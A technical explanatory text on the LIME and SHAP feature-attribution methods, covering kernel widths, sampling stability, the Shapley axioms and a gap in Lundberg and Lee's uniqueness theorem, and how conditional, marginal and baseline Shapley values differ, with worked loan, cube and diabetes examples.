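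LIME's use of ranges can also credit a feature for model behavior far from the input being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on two features. Its output was high in one small area and flat elsewhere. They then used LIME to explain inputs that were far from that area but in the same range for the first feature. The first feature got a large coefficient, even though small changes to it would not have changed the prediction.

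### Very small widths

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found that a narrow kernel can ruin the explanation, even though a smooth function looks almost straight from close up. They explained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to classify wines, with the ranges turned off so that LIME worked on the measured values. For one wine, reducing the kernel width from 0.75, which they give as the default, to 0.1 made every attribution zero. Raising it to 100 changed the order of the features.

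The zeros at a width of 0.1 come from the sample weights combined with a ridge penalty, which LIME's default code adds to discourage large coefficients. The penalty normally makes no visible difference. At this width, though, nearly all the weight is on the explained input itself, and a constant fits that single point perfectly. A copy of the cube's input with one feature off has a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so even a small penalty pushes both coefficients to practically zero. Without the penalty, the exact fit of the cube approaches (215, 91) as the width shrinks.

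Garreau and von Luxburg also observe that the penalty begins to matter at small widths. They claim that the coefficients go to zero as the width does, even without a penalty, but their formula for linear models contradicts this because it doesn't contain the width.

Published accounts differ on LIME's default kernel width, σ, for tabular data. Gaudel and colleagues give 0.75. For d features, Garreau and von Luxburg give 0.75d in their first paper and √(0.75d) in their second. With 12 features, these widths are 0.75, 9 and 3. The papers also differ in whether they divide the squared distance by σ² or 2σ², so a reported width is hard to interpret without its formula.

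S-LIME, Gaudel and colleagues' alternative, draws the copies close to the explained input and weights them all equally. In these copies a feature can be partly off, such as an image patch that has faded slightly towards black. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the slopes of the output with respect to this fading. For the cube they would be 5 × 108 = 540 and 1 × 108 = 108. LIME's own small-width limit is (215, 91), because even its closest altered copies have a whole feature off. So "as local as possible" has two meanings, which lead to very different attributions.

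Gaudel and colleagues tested LIME and S-LIME on models whose important features they could read directly. For a logistic regression on Compas, a dataset about the risk that defendants reoffend, S-LIME found all the important features and LIME found 52% of them, each at its best-fitting width. The surrogate's fit to the model (R², where 1 is perfect) was 1.00 for S-LIME and 0.42 for LIME. The gap in R² probably overstates S-LIME's advantage, since almost any smooth function is easy to fit over a short enough distance, but the share of features found doesn't have this weakness.

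For decision trees, the two methods did about equally well. A tree's output moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and S-LIME with a very small width returns only zeros. S-LIME has no version for text because the model cannot process a half-deleted word. The best width can also differ greatly between inputs to the same model. For three inputs to one deep neural network, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

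### Running LIME twice

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. For the cube, if the pattern with both features off happens to come up twice as often as each of the others, its total weight doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, and the fit changes from (185, 61) to about (176, 52).

LIME weights its samples, and the more unequal the weights, the fewer samples effectively count. A narrow kernel therefore tends to make sampling noise worse. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the weighting as their reason for calling LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise," but it is a weak reason.

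In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested the stability of LIME on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and a different set of three features determined the answer in each. They trained a random forest on this data, ran LIME 100 times on one input from each region, and recorded the top three features each time. The top three varied between runs. LIME also tended to pick the three features the tree used to divide the regions, and in several regions it mostly missed the features that determined the answer there.

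More samples reduce the variation between runs, but they don't help LIME find the local features if it samples too widely. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten times closer to an input in one region, LIME picked out the three correct features.

LIME was stable in another test by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk score used in US courts. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, which included race and age. This agreement shows that sampling noise is small in these cases, but not that LIME would select the same features with another kernel width.

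In theory, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, but the available guarantees are very loose. Mardaoui and Garreau's bound on the number of samples needed for text contains the factor e^(10/ν²), where ν is the width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor is more than 10⁶⁹. In practice, far fewer samples are enough, at least for simple models. In their experiments on small decision trees and linear models, the coefficients from 5,000 samples closely matched the theoretical values. A user can check whether the number of samples is large enough by running LIME several times and comparing the results.

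Gaudel and colleagues summarise three remedies. DLIME replaces the random copies with real training examples from the cluster closest to the explained input. ALIME defines a more realistic neighbourhood using a neural network that has learned the structure of the data. OptiLIME searches for the width that best balances fit and stability, since instability grows as the width shrinks. All three had been proposed only for tabular data. They can make LIME's explanations more repeatable, but the explanations then depend on how the data was clustered, the network trained or the balance defined.

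### Does LIME measure slopes, and does it depend only on the model?

Bordt and colleagues, who argue that attributions have no unique answer, write that LIME "looks at the gradient of the decision function" at the explained input. The gradient is the function's slopes, one per feature. This description fits a version of LIME that makes small changes to the original feature values when explaining a smooth model. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a result by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) that LIME without ranges is close to slope-based methods, and S-LIME is designed to approach the slopes.

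It fits the default versions less well. For tabular data, LIME's coefficient for years in the loan example was −4, although the slope is +1. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 × the model's weight × the word's TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in this text but rare in others. Apart from the constant, this is weight times value, the middle row of the table for the loan formula. For the cube, both slopes at (5, 1) are 108, but LIME's coefficient for x1 exceeds that for x2 by 124 at every width.

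Bordt and colleagues contrast LIME with SHAP, which compares the explained input with a reference population. This contrast can give the impression that LIME depends only on the model, or even only on its decision boundary, which separates the inputs it accepts from those it rejects.

LIME's output depends on more than the decision boundary. A lender who approves every applicant with (x1 + x2)³ above 64 makes the same decisions as one who approves every applicant with x1 + x2 above 4. But LIME gives (185, 61) for the first function at a width of 1.2, and (5, 1) for the second at any width. The two explanations would agree only if LIME explained the yes-or-no decision, which Ribeiro and colleagues allow as an alternative to the probability.

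For tables, even the complete model doesn't determine LIME's explanation. By default, the code uses a dataset supplied by the user to set the boundaries of the ranges and calculate the average and spread of the values within each range, then draws its copies using these figures. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that this dataset need not be the model's training data. If the lender supplied a dataset of people newer to their jobs, with range averages of 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, the refused applicant's coefficient for years would be −2 instead of −4, although neither her form nor the model had changed. LIME for tables therefore has a reference dataset, as SHAP does, but it is less visible because it enters through the ranges and the sampling.

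## What does SHAP compute, and what does it assume?

SHAP attributes a prediction to the model's features by calculating Shapley values. These depend on the value function v(S), which is the model's output when only the features in S are known. They also depend on giving equal weight to every order in which the features could become known.

### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. There, v(S) is what the group S would earn without the others. Feature attribution treats the features as the team members and the model's output as the earnings.

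Aaron Fisher gives an example with hypothetical probabilities in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, an online comment on Lundberg and Lee's paper. A health-care worker has a fever, a positive swab test and no dry cough, and an analyst puts the probability of COVID-19 at 98%. The analyst would have given different probabilities knowing only some of these facts.

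| Known facts | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| No cough | 5% |
| Fever | 20% |
| Positive swab | 96% |
| No cough, fever | 15% |
| No cough, positive swab | 93% |
| Fever, positive swab | 99% |
| All three | 98% |

The analyst could learn the three facts in six orders. In each order, a fact's contribution is the change in probability, in percentage points, when the analyst learns it.

| Order | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
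|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, fever, swab | −5 | +10 | +83 |
| Cough, swab, fever | −5 | +5 | +88 |
| Fever, cough, swab | −5 | +10 | +83 |
| Fever, swab, cough | −1 | +10 | +79 |
| Swab, cough, fever | −3 | +5 | +86 |
| Swab, fever, cough | −1 | +3 | +86 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −3.3 | +7.2 | +84.2 |

The fever adds 10 points if the analyst learns of it before the swab result, but only 3 or 5 points afterwards, when the probability is already close to 100%. Each row adds up to 88, the difference between 98% and 10%, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

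The Shapley formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. For n features, the share of feature i is:

φi = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S and i) − v(S))

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the fraction of the n! orders in which the features before i are exactly those in S, and there are |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! such orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each single feature that could come before it, and 1/3 when it comes last. For the fever, this gives 10/3 + 10/6 + 3/6 + 5/3 ≈ 7.2.

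*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists the four classical axioms that together allow only this formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value with all features known minus the value with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get equal shares.
- Dummy (or null player): a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

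These axioms allow only one attribution because any value function is a sum of terms for single features and for groups of features. A group's term is worth some amount c when all the features in the group are known and nothing otherwise. Features outside the group are dummies for this term and get zero. Features inside it are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which add up to c by efficiency. By linearity, each feature's total attribution is the sum of its shares across all the terms. However, the dummy axiom applies to the value function v, so it guarantees zero for a feature that the model ignores only if the feature also never changes v.

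Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, show how this equal division can mislead. Their example is the function x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.3. At the input (1, −0.7), the separate effect of x1 is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. These cancel, giving x1 a SHAP value of zero, so a reader could easily conclude that x1 doesn't matter.

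### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

Lundberg and Lee start from an explanation model, their name for a surrogate:

g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + φ2z2 + …

As in LIME's surrogate, each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent. The other five methods in Lundberg and Lee's framework, including DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, also have this form. Lundberg and Lee had already presented a similar additive representation in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). Their 2017 paper adds three properties that such a formula should have.

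Local accuracy requires g to equal f(x) when every feature of the explained input is present. LIME's surrogate for the cube function did not meet this requirement at a kernel width of 1.2, because it returned 206 instead of 216.

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input being explained, such as a word that does not occur in the text, gets an attribution of zero. This is easily confused with the dummy axiom, which concerns features that make no difference to the model's output. If an applicant has filled in every field of the loan form, missingness has no effect.

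Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not be smaller in the second. For example, if a developer changes the cube function so that switching on x1 adds 10 more than before, with or without x2, the attribution of x1 must not fall. Its Shapley value rises from 170 to 180.

Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 states that, for a given way of treating absent features, only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties. They based it on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity (*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, 2023). Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency, and consistency to strong monotonicity. Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they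 believed consistency already implied it.

### The missing symmetry condition

Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample. Let f = x1 × x2 × x3. All three features equal 1 in the explained input, and absent features are almost certainly 0. This works like the lender's three checks, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/3.

Always introducing the features in the order x1, x2, x3 gives (0, 0, 1) instead. This rule meets all three properties:

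1. The numbers add up to 1, so it has local accuracy.
2. No feature is missing from the explained input, so missingness requires nothing.
3. The attribution of x3 is always what it adds to x1 and x2. If a new model increases or preserves its contribution to every set, it does so for this set too. The same argument works for x1 and x2, so the rule is consistent.

Fisher proves more generally that any weighting of the orders meets the properties, as long as the weights are not negative and add up to 1. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam (van Batenburg, 2025), gives a second counterexample. Two interchangeable features have a value of 0 for neither, 1 for either one alone and 3 for both. The thesis's fixed-order rule gives them 2 and 1, while their Shapley values are 1.5 each.

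Fisher left open whether every rule that meets the properties is a weighting of orders, but some are not. One counterexample takes the Shapley values for two features, then always adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The total stays the same, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because it compares the same feature in two models and the added constant is the same in both. For the cube, this rule gives (171, 45). For a model that ignores both features, it gives (1, −1), so without symmetry the three properties don't guarantee that a dummy feature gets zero.

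Van Batenburg and Fisher both trace the mistake to a proof in Lundberg and Lee's supplement, specifically a step that swaps two features. The swap is valid only if the features' names cannot affect the attribution, which the three properties do not guarantee.

Adding symmetry repairs the theorem. Van Batenburg proves the repaired version in full, with symmetry and consistency restricted to the features present in the explained input. The restriction is necessary because a present feature could otherwise be interchangeable with an absent one. Symmetry would then require equal shares and missingness would require zero for the absent feature, so both would get zero and the shares might not add up to the correct total.

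Fisher discussed his comment with the paper's authors and thanks Lundberg for his help. He also mentions their errata, which correct a different mistake, a typo in the printed Shapley formula. Lee (2022) lists symmetry among the axioms of the Shapley value in lecture slides, but that is standard in game theory and doesn't retract the claim about SHAP. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, still gives the theorem in its original form, with only the three properties.

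The correction doesn't change any SHAP values, since the Shapley formula already weights all orders equally. But it makes equal weighting an explicit assumption, and Fisher gives a reason to question it. Health-care workers rarely take a swab before they check for symptoms. If the swab always came last, the fever would get 10 points instead of 7.2, and the swab 83 instead of 84.2. A loan application, however, arrives all at once, and it's hard to see why income should come before years employed.

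Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's own explanations. Thirty people explained a sickness score that was 2 for someone with both fever and cough, 5 for someone with only one of them and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom adds 5 to the score if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. Another 52 people divided $5 among three men whose joint profit in dollars equaled the highest number of questions any one of them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, which gives Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0.

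People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. However, Lundberg and Lee used only the most common answer in each group, and dividing earnings is the task Shapley designed his value for. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would want credit scores explained the same way.

### What the model outputs when features are unknown

The theorem takes the value function as given, so Lundberg and Lee had to choose one. They define SHAP values with:

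v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S]

This is the average output over all inputs that match the explained input on the features in S. When S is empty, it is the average over the whole population. Shapley values based on this average are called conditional Shapley values.

The average can be hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee offer two optional simplifications. The first is to assume that the features are independent. Software can then draw values for the unknown features from the whole reference dataset, regardless of the known features' values, which gives marginal Shapley values.

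The four loan applicants show the difference. Their incomes and years employed are A (3, 1), B (1, 5), C (5, 4) and D (3, 6), and the score is 2 × income + years employed. If only A's income of 3 is known, the average score of the applicants with that income, A and D, is 9.5. If income stays at 3 but the years are drawn from all four applicants, whose average is 4, the average score is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10.

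| Known about A | v from matching applicants | v from all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Income | 9.5 | 10 |
| Years employed | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |
| Shapley value of income | −0.25 | 0 |
| Shapley value of years employed | −2.75 | −3 |

So even for this linear model, SHAP's best-known result, weight × (value − average), holds only under the first simplification. With matching applicants, A's income gets a small negative share because the two people who earn £30,000 score slightly below average as a group.

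The second simplification assumes that the model is linear. Instead of averaging many outputs, software can then set each unknown feature to its average and run the model once. This doesn't change the Shapley values for the loan formula, but for the cube and the population of −1 and +1, it changes them from (176, 40) to (170, 46). These are the Baseline Shapley values with the average member of the population as the baseline.

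Lundberg and Lee treat both simplifications as approximations. But when the assumptions are false, the software returns exact or estimated Shapley values for a different value function. Researchers disagree about whether the marginal version is a poor approximation or the better choice when features are correlated.

### KernelSHAP: LIME's regression with other weights

KernelSHAP calculates Shapley values with the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, so it works on any black box. Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 2 gives the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. For a pattern with k of the M features on, the weight is:

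(M − 1) / [(number of patterns with k features on) × k × (M − k)]

SHAP gives the most weight to patterns with very few or nearly all features on, and the least to patterns with about half on. LIME's weights instead fall with distance from the explained input. With 12 features, a SHAP pattern with exactly one feature on or exactly one off has a weight of 1/12, 252 times the weight of a pattern with six on. According to the documentation for Alibi, another explanation library, the intuition is that you learn most about a feature by removing only that feature or by removing everything else.

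When all features are on or all are off, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression must fit those two patterns exactly. The intercept must equal the output when no features are known, and the intercept plus all the coefficients must equal f(x). Software can avoid the infinite weights by using these two equations to eliminate two unknowns before fitting the rest.

For the cube with a baseline of zero, the two conditions are φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 216. The remaining two patterns have equal weights of 1/2, so the regression minimises:

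½ × (125 − φ1)² + ½ × (1 − φ2)²

Replacing φ2 with 216 − φ1 turns the second term into ½ × (φ1 − 215)². The minimum is halfway between 125 and 215, so φ1 = 170 and φ2 = 46. The surrogate is exact at (0, 0) and (5, 1) but 45 too high when only one feature is on. LIME with a very large width also found 170 and 46, but its intercept was −22.5, so its surrogate was not exact at (0, 0) or (5, 1).

Theorem 2 also removes LIME's complexity penalty, so the explanation is not limited to K features. For the lender with three checks, equal weights over all eight patterns gave each check 1/4. Under Theorem 2, the explanation must fit exactly when no checks are present and when all three are, so the coefficients must add up to 1. Since the checks are interchangeable, each gets 1/3.

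With 12 features and 100 rows of background data, an exact calculation needs about 400,000 model outputs, 100 for each of the 4,096 patterns. By default, the R package kernelshap calculates exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more than eight. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments on two decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer model outputs than the older Shapley sampling method for similar accuracy. LIME's values could differ considerably from those of both methods.

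The theorem applies to any value function, so the software still has to use a particular one. In the SHAP package, which Lundberg and Lee released with their paper, KernelSHAP users supply a background dataset, the package's name for a reference dataset. Gevaert and Saeys accordingly classify KernelSHAP as marginal and Lundberg and Lee's original definition as conditional. In the documentation of these packages, "exact" therefore means exact for the chosen background data, not that the results are the conditional values in the paper's definition.

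### TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP

TreeSHAP is a faster method for decision trees and tree ensembles, and it has two modes that return different quantities. The interventional mode draws values for unknown features from a background dataset, regardless of the known ones, so it computes marginal Shapley values. The path-dependent mode needs no background dataset. It follows the applicant's branch wherever the tree checks a known feature. Where the tree checks an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way.

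Suppose the lender replaces the loan formula with a small decision tree. The tree refuses anyone with three years or less in the job (output 0). It approves the rest if their income is above £20,000 (output 1) and otherwise refuses them. It approves C and D and refuses A and B, so the average output is 0.5.

If only D's six years in the job are known, the interventional mode uses the incomes of all four applicants. Three are above £20,000, so v is 0.75. The path-dependent mode uses only the three training examples that reached the income check. Two of them passed, so v is 0.67.

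| Method | Income | Years employed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley, matching applicants only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Path-dependent values are therefore not the conditional values of the original definition either. Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg which distribution the method assumed, and he answered "the distribution generated by the tree".

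The default depends on the software and how it is called. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the SHAP package used the interventional mode whenever the user supplied background data. Since version 0.47, its "auto" setting has kept this behavior and chosen the path-dependent mode when there is no background data. The shapiq library uses the path-dependent mode unless the user asks for the interventional one. If a report on a tree model mentions only "SHAP values", readers therefore can't tell which quantity was computed.

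The units can also differ. For a two-class model from XGBoost, a tree library, the SHAP package explains the log-odds by default. For a random forest classifier from the library scikit-learn, it explains probabilities. XGBoost users can ask for probabilities instead, but only in the interventional mode.

Deep SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee proposed for neural networks, combines Shapley values for the parts of a network. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. For x1 × x2 × x3, again with all features 1 and a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies x1 by x2 and then the result by x3, but (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies x2 by x3 first. The two networks return the same output for every input, and Baseline Shapley applied to the whole function gives each feature 1/3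 in both cases.

### LIME and SHAP side by side

LIME and SHAP both produce a linear formula in on/off features, but the numbers in the two formulas have different meanings.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which simple formula best imitates the model on altered copies of this input? | How much does each feature contribute to the difference between this prediction and the average one? |
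| Meaning of absence | Word deleted, image patch greyed out, or table value taken from another range | Value drawn from background data; in path-dependent TreeSHAP, a weighted average over branches |
| Weighting | Falls with distance from the explained input, at a rate set by the kernel width | Fixed by the Shapley formula, with equal weight for every order |
| Use of data | For tables, to set the ranges and draw the copies | As background data, or as training counts stored in the tree |
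| Completeness | No | Yes, relative to the chosen starting value |
| Units | Change in output when a feature goes from off to on; per unit of the feature if LIME uses raw values | Units of the model's output |

The loan formula shows the difference in units. If the user turns off LIME's ranges and fits the surrogate to the raw values, the surrogate can match the formula exactly. LIME then returns the same slopes for all four applicants, 2 for income and 1 for years employed, at any reasonable kernel width, apart from a tiny effect of the ridge penalty. If the software first divides each feature by its standard deviation, LIME returns each slope multiplied by that standard deviation.

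For A, marginal SHAP gives 0 for income and −3 for years employed; for B, it gives −4 and +1. With its default ranges off, LIME reports the slope for A's years employed, which is positive, while SHAP reports the contribution relative to the average, which is negative. Both are correct for this linear model. With the ranges on, LIME's coefficient for A's years employed was −4, matching SHAP's sign. Anyone comparing LIME and SHAP charts therefore has to check whether the ranges are on before treating a difference in sign as a disagreement about the model.

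## Does the Shapley uniqueness theorem single out one attribution?

The Shapley theorem guarantees a single attribution for a given value function v, but a model and the input being explained do not determine v. The theorem therefore cannot single out one attribution for a prediction. Its axioms apply to a game in which v already assigns a worth to every group of players, and they include no rule for turning a loan model into such a game. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, for example, defines symmetry purely by how much two players add to v.

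Sundararajan and Najmi's paper is about this gap. Some of the earlier methods they list retrain the model for every set of features, some average over various distributions, and some substitute values from a baseline. Most of these methods divide one prediction among its features, and all of them use the Shapley value or an extension of it, yet they return different numbers.

Sundararajan and Najmi posted a preprint in August 2019 and published the paper in July 2020 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the preprint's abstract, they call the uniqueness result "meaningless" because of these differences. They call it "inapplicable" in the ICML abstract, which is fairer, because the theorem is true for every v and each method gives the only Shapley attribution for its own v. But the theorem provides no reason to prefer one v to another.

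### Three value functions

Sundararajan and Najmi compare three ways of getting v from a model f and an explained input x.

| Method | v(S), the output when only the features in S are known | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | Average of f over the cases that match x on the features in S | A distribution, usually the training data |
| Baseline Shapley | f with the features in S taken from x and the rest from x′ | A baseline x′ |
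| Random Baseline Shapley | Average of the Baseline Shapley v over many baselines x′ | A distribution of baselines |

Conditional Shapley is Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP, and Random Baseline Shapley is the same as marginal Shapley.

The three give different attributions in a small example. The model is f(x, y) = y², so it ignores x. Nearly all cases are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the average output is very close to 2.5, the mean of 1 and 4. The input being explained is a very rare case, (5, 5), with an output of 25.

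| Known features | Conditional v | Marginal v | Baseline v, with x′ = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| y = 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Shapley value of x** | **11.25** | **0** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of y** | **11.25** | **22.5** | **24** |

Conditional Shapley gives x half the credit, although the model never uses it. The only case with x = 5 also has y = 5, so anyone who learns x can work out y and the output. Whichever feature comes first in an order therefore gets all 22.5 units, and each comes first in half of the orders. Baseline and marginal Shapley give x no credit, because they change x without changing y, which leaves the output the same. Changing the baseline to (1, 2) lowers y's Baseline Shapley value from 24 to 21, and the average of the two is the marginal value of 22.5.

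This does not violate Shapley's dummy axiom, because learning x changes v from 2.5 to 25, so x is a dummy only in the model and not in the game. Gevaert and Saeys therefore separate game-theoretic axioms, which concern v, from what they call functional axioms, which concern the model's behaviour. People who read "a dummy feature gets zero" in a description of SHAP probably take it as a functional axiom, which conditional Shapley does not satisfy.

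Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional Shapley could mislead fairness audits. If a lender must not use a certain feature and its model ignores it, the method may still give the feature a large share, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the lender used it. *The Explanation Game* makes the same complaint about SHAP's formulation. The share is still informative, because the forbidden feature helps to predict the model's output. Whether an explanation should include such information is a separate question, and some researchers defend the marginal version on causal grounds.

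### Rare values and smoothing

When the data is a finite list of cases, a simple procedure gives the conditional Shapley values. It takes the features in some order. At each step, it deletes every case that does not match the explained input on the next feature, and credits that feature with the change in the model's average output over the remaining cases. It then averages each feature's credits over all orders.

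If no other case in the data shares a value with the explained input, the first step always deletes every other case. The first feature then gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average output, and the rest get nothing. Since each feature comes first equally often, all features get equal shares, however the model uses them.

This makes the attributions very sensitive to tiny changes in the data. Among the four loan applicants, A and D both earn £30,000, and conditional Shapley gives A −0.25 for income and −2.75 for years employed. If D earned £30,010 instead, nobody else would match A's income, and A would get almost exactly −1.5 for each feature, even though A's form and the lender's formula are the same. Exact matches are rare for continuous features such as income or blood pressure, so having no match is the normal case.

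The usual remedy is smoothing, which treats nearby values as matches. If incomes within £1,000 of each other match, D counts again and A's attribution returns to about (−0.25, −2.75). If incomes within £20,000 match, all four applicants count, so learning A's income no longer changes the average, and the attribution is (0, −3). The width of this window affects the result, much as the kernel width does in LIME, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for choosing the width.

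### The diabetes study

Sundararajan and Najmi checked whether these effects occur in a public dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The outcome measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. They fitted a linear model with lasso, and only three features kept a nonzero coefficient: body mass index (399), the fifth serum measurement (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The model explained 35% of the variance in the outcome.

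They then compared attributions for 20 patients. Conditional Shapley gave nonzero attributions to the seven features that the model ignores, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. With a tiny amount of noise in the data, conditional Shapley gave all ten features identical attributions. Smoothing removed this extreme sensitivity, but the results differed between windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

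Baseline Shapley must assign zero to an ignored feature, because changing that feature cannot change the output. The nonzero conditional attributions are an empirical result with two possible causes. An ignored feature may be correlated with one that the model uses, or its value may be so rare that it identifies the patient. Without smoothing, the study cannot separate these causes. It still shows that the problem arises with an ordinary dataset and a model simple enough to read, but one dataset and 20 patients are too few to estimate how large the problem usually is.

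### Is conditional Shapley linear?

The February 2020 preprint also claims that conditional Shapley violates linearity, the axiom that a feature's attribution for the sum of two functions equals the sum of its attributions for each function. This claim is wrong when the set of features is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same data as before and add the functions y² and x. They treat y² as a function of y alone, which gives y the full 22.5, and x as a function of x alone, which gives y 0. For the sum, y² + x, each feature gets half of 30 − 3.5, or 13.25. Since 22.5 + 0 is not 13.25, they conclude that linearity fails.

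But the list of features has changed between the calculations. If both features are on the list throughout, the numbers add up:

| Function | Share of x | Share of y |
|---|---|---|
| y² | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | 2 | 2 |
| y² + x | 13.25 | 13.25 |

This holds for any two functions. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so v for the sum of two functions is the sum of their v's, and the Shapley formula is linear in v. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity on the diabetes data for an ensemble of two small trees. Exact calculations that use the same features, data and smoothing for both trees cannot produce such failures, so something besides the function must have differed.

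The example does reveal a real weakness in conditional Shapley, because its attributions depend on which unused features are on the list. Suppose the lender's dataset also contains an application number, unique to each applicant, which the scoring formula ignores. A's number identifies her row and therefore her score, so v is 7 for any set of features that includes it. Conditional Shapley then gives the application number and years employed −1.42 each, and income −0.17. Without the number, years employed had −2.75. Marginal and Baseline Shapley give the number zero and leave the other shares unchanged.

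### When do the three versions agree?

If the features are independent, conditional and marginal Shapley are equal. If the model is also linear, both equal Baseline Shapley with the average input as the baseline.

Sundararajan and Najmi construct an artificial population in which each feature, independently of the others, almost always has its baseline value and only very rarely its value in the input being explained. They prove that, for any model and any baseline, the conditional Shapley values for this population approach the Baseline Shapley values as the rare values become rarer. The two methods can therefore share one formula and differ only in the population, although this artificial population does not resemble real data.

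Shuffling each column of the data separately makes the features independent, but it also changes the reference population and therefore the attribution. The older method QII uses such a shuffled distribution. Suppose f = x1 × x2, the explained input is (1, 1), and the data contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. The average output is 0.5, and marginal Shapley gives each feature 0.25. Shuffling adds the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lowers the average output to 0.25 and raises each feature's attribution to 0.375.

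### Axioms about the model

Baseline Shapley needs no distribution, and Sundararajan and Najmi give it a uniqueness result of its own, with axioms about f instead of v. Dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry are not enough for this. When features can vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy all four, including Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients. The result for Baseline Shapley therefore adds affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, and a parallel result for Integrated Gradients adds affine scale invariance and proportionality:

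- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point leaves the attributions unchanged, provided the model, the input and the baseline all change accordingly. It must not matter whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of that feature in the explained input must not lower its attribution.
- Proportionality: if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values.

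Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, but only Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity. Only Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which is why it alone divided the cube in the ratio of the feature values, 5 to 1.

The smaller of two features, min(x1, x2), shows the opposite failure. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the smaller feature:

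| Explained input | Output | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (5, 4) | 4 | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| (5, 6) | 5 | (2.5, 2.5) | (5, 0) |

When x2 rises from 4 to 6, the output rises from 4 to 5, but x2's attribution under Integrated Gradients falls from 4 to 0. If x1 and x2 were ingredients that a recipe needs in equal amounts, the second would lose all its credit as soon as there was more of it than of the first. This is reasonable if the question is which ingredient limits the amount produced, but odd if it is what each ingredient contributes.

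The February 2020 preprint gives mistaken Baseline Shapley figures of 2.5 and −1.5 at (5, 1). Leaving absent features out of the minimum, instead of setting them to 0, would produce these figures. The minimum would then be 5 with x1 alone, and adding x2 would lower it to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi interpret the negative figure as x2 "trying to decrease" the minimum, but under their definition raising x2 can never lower the output.

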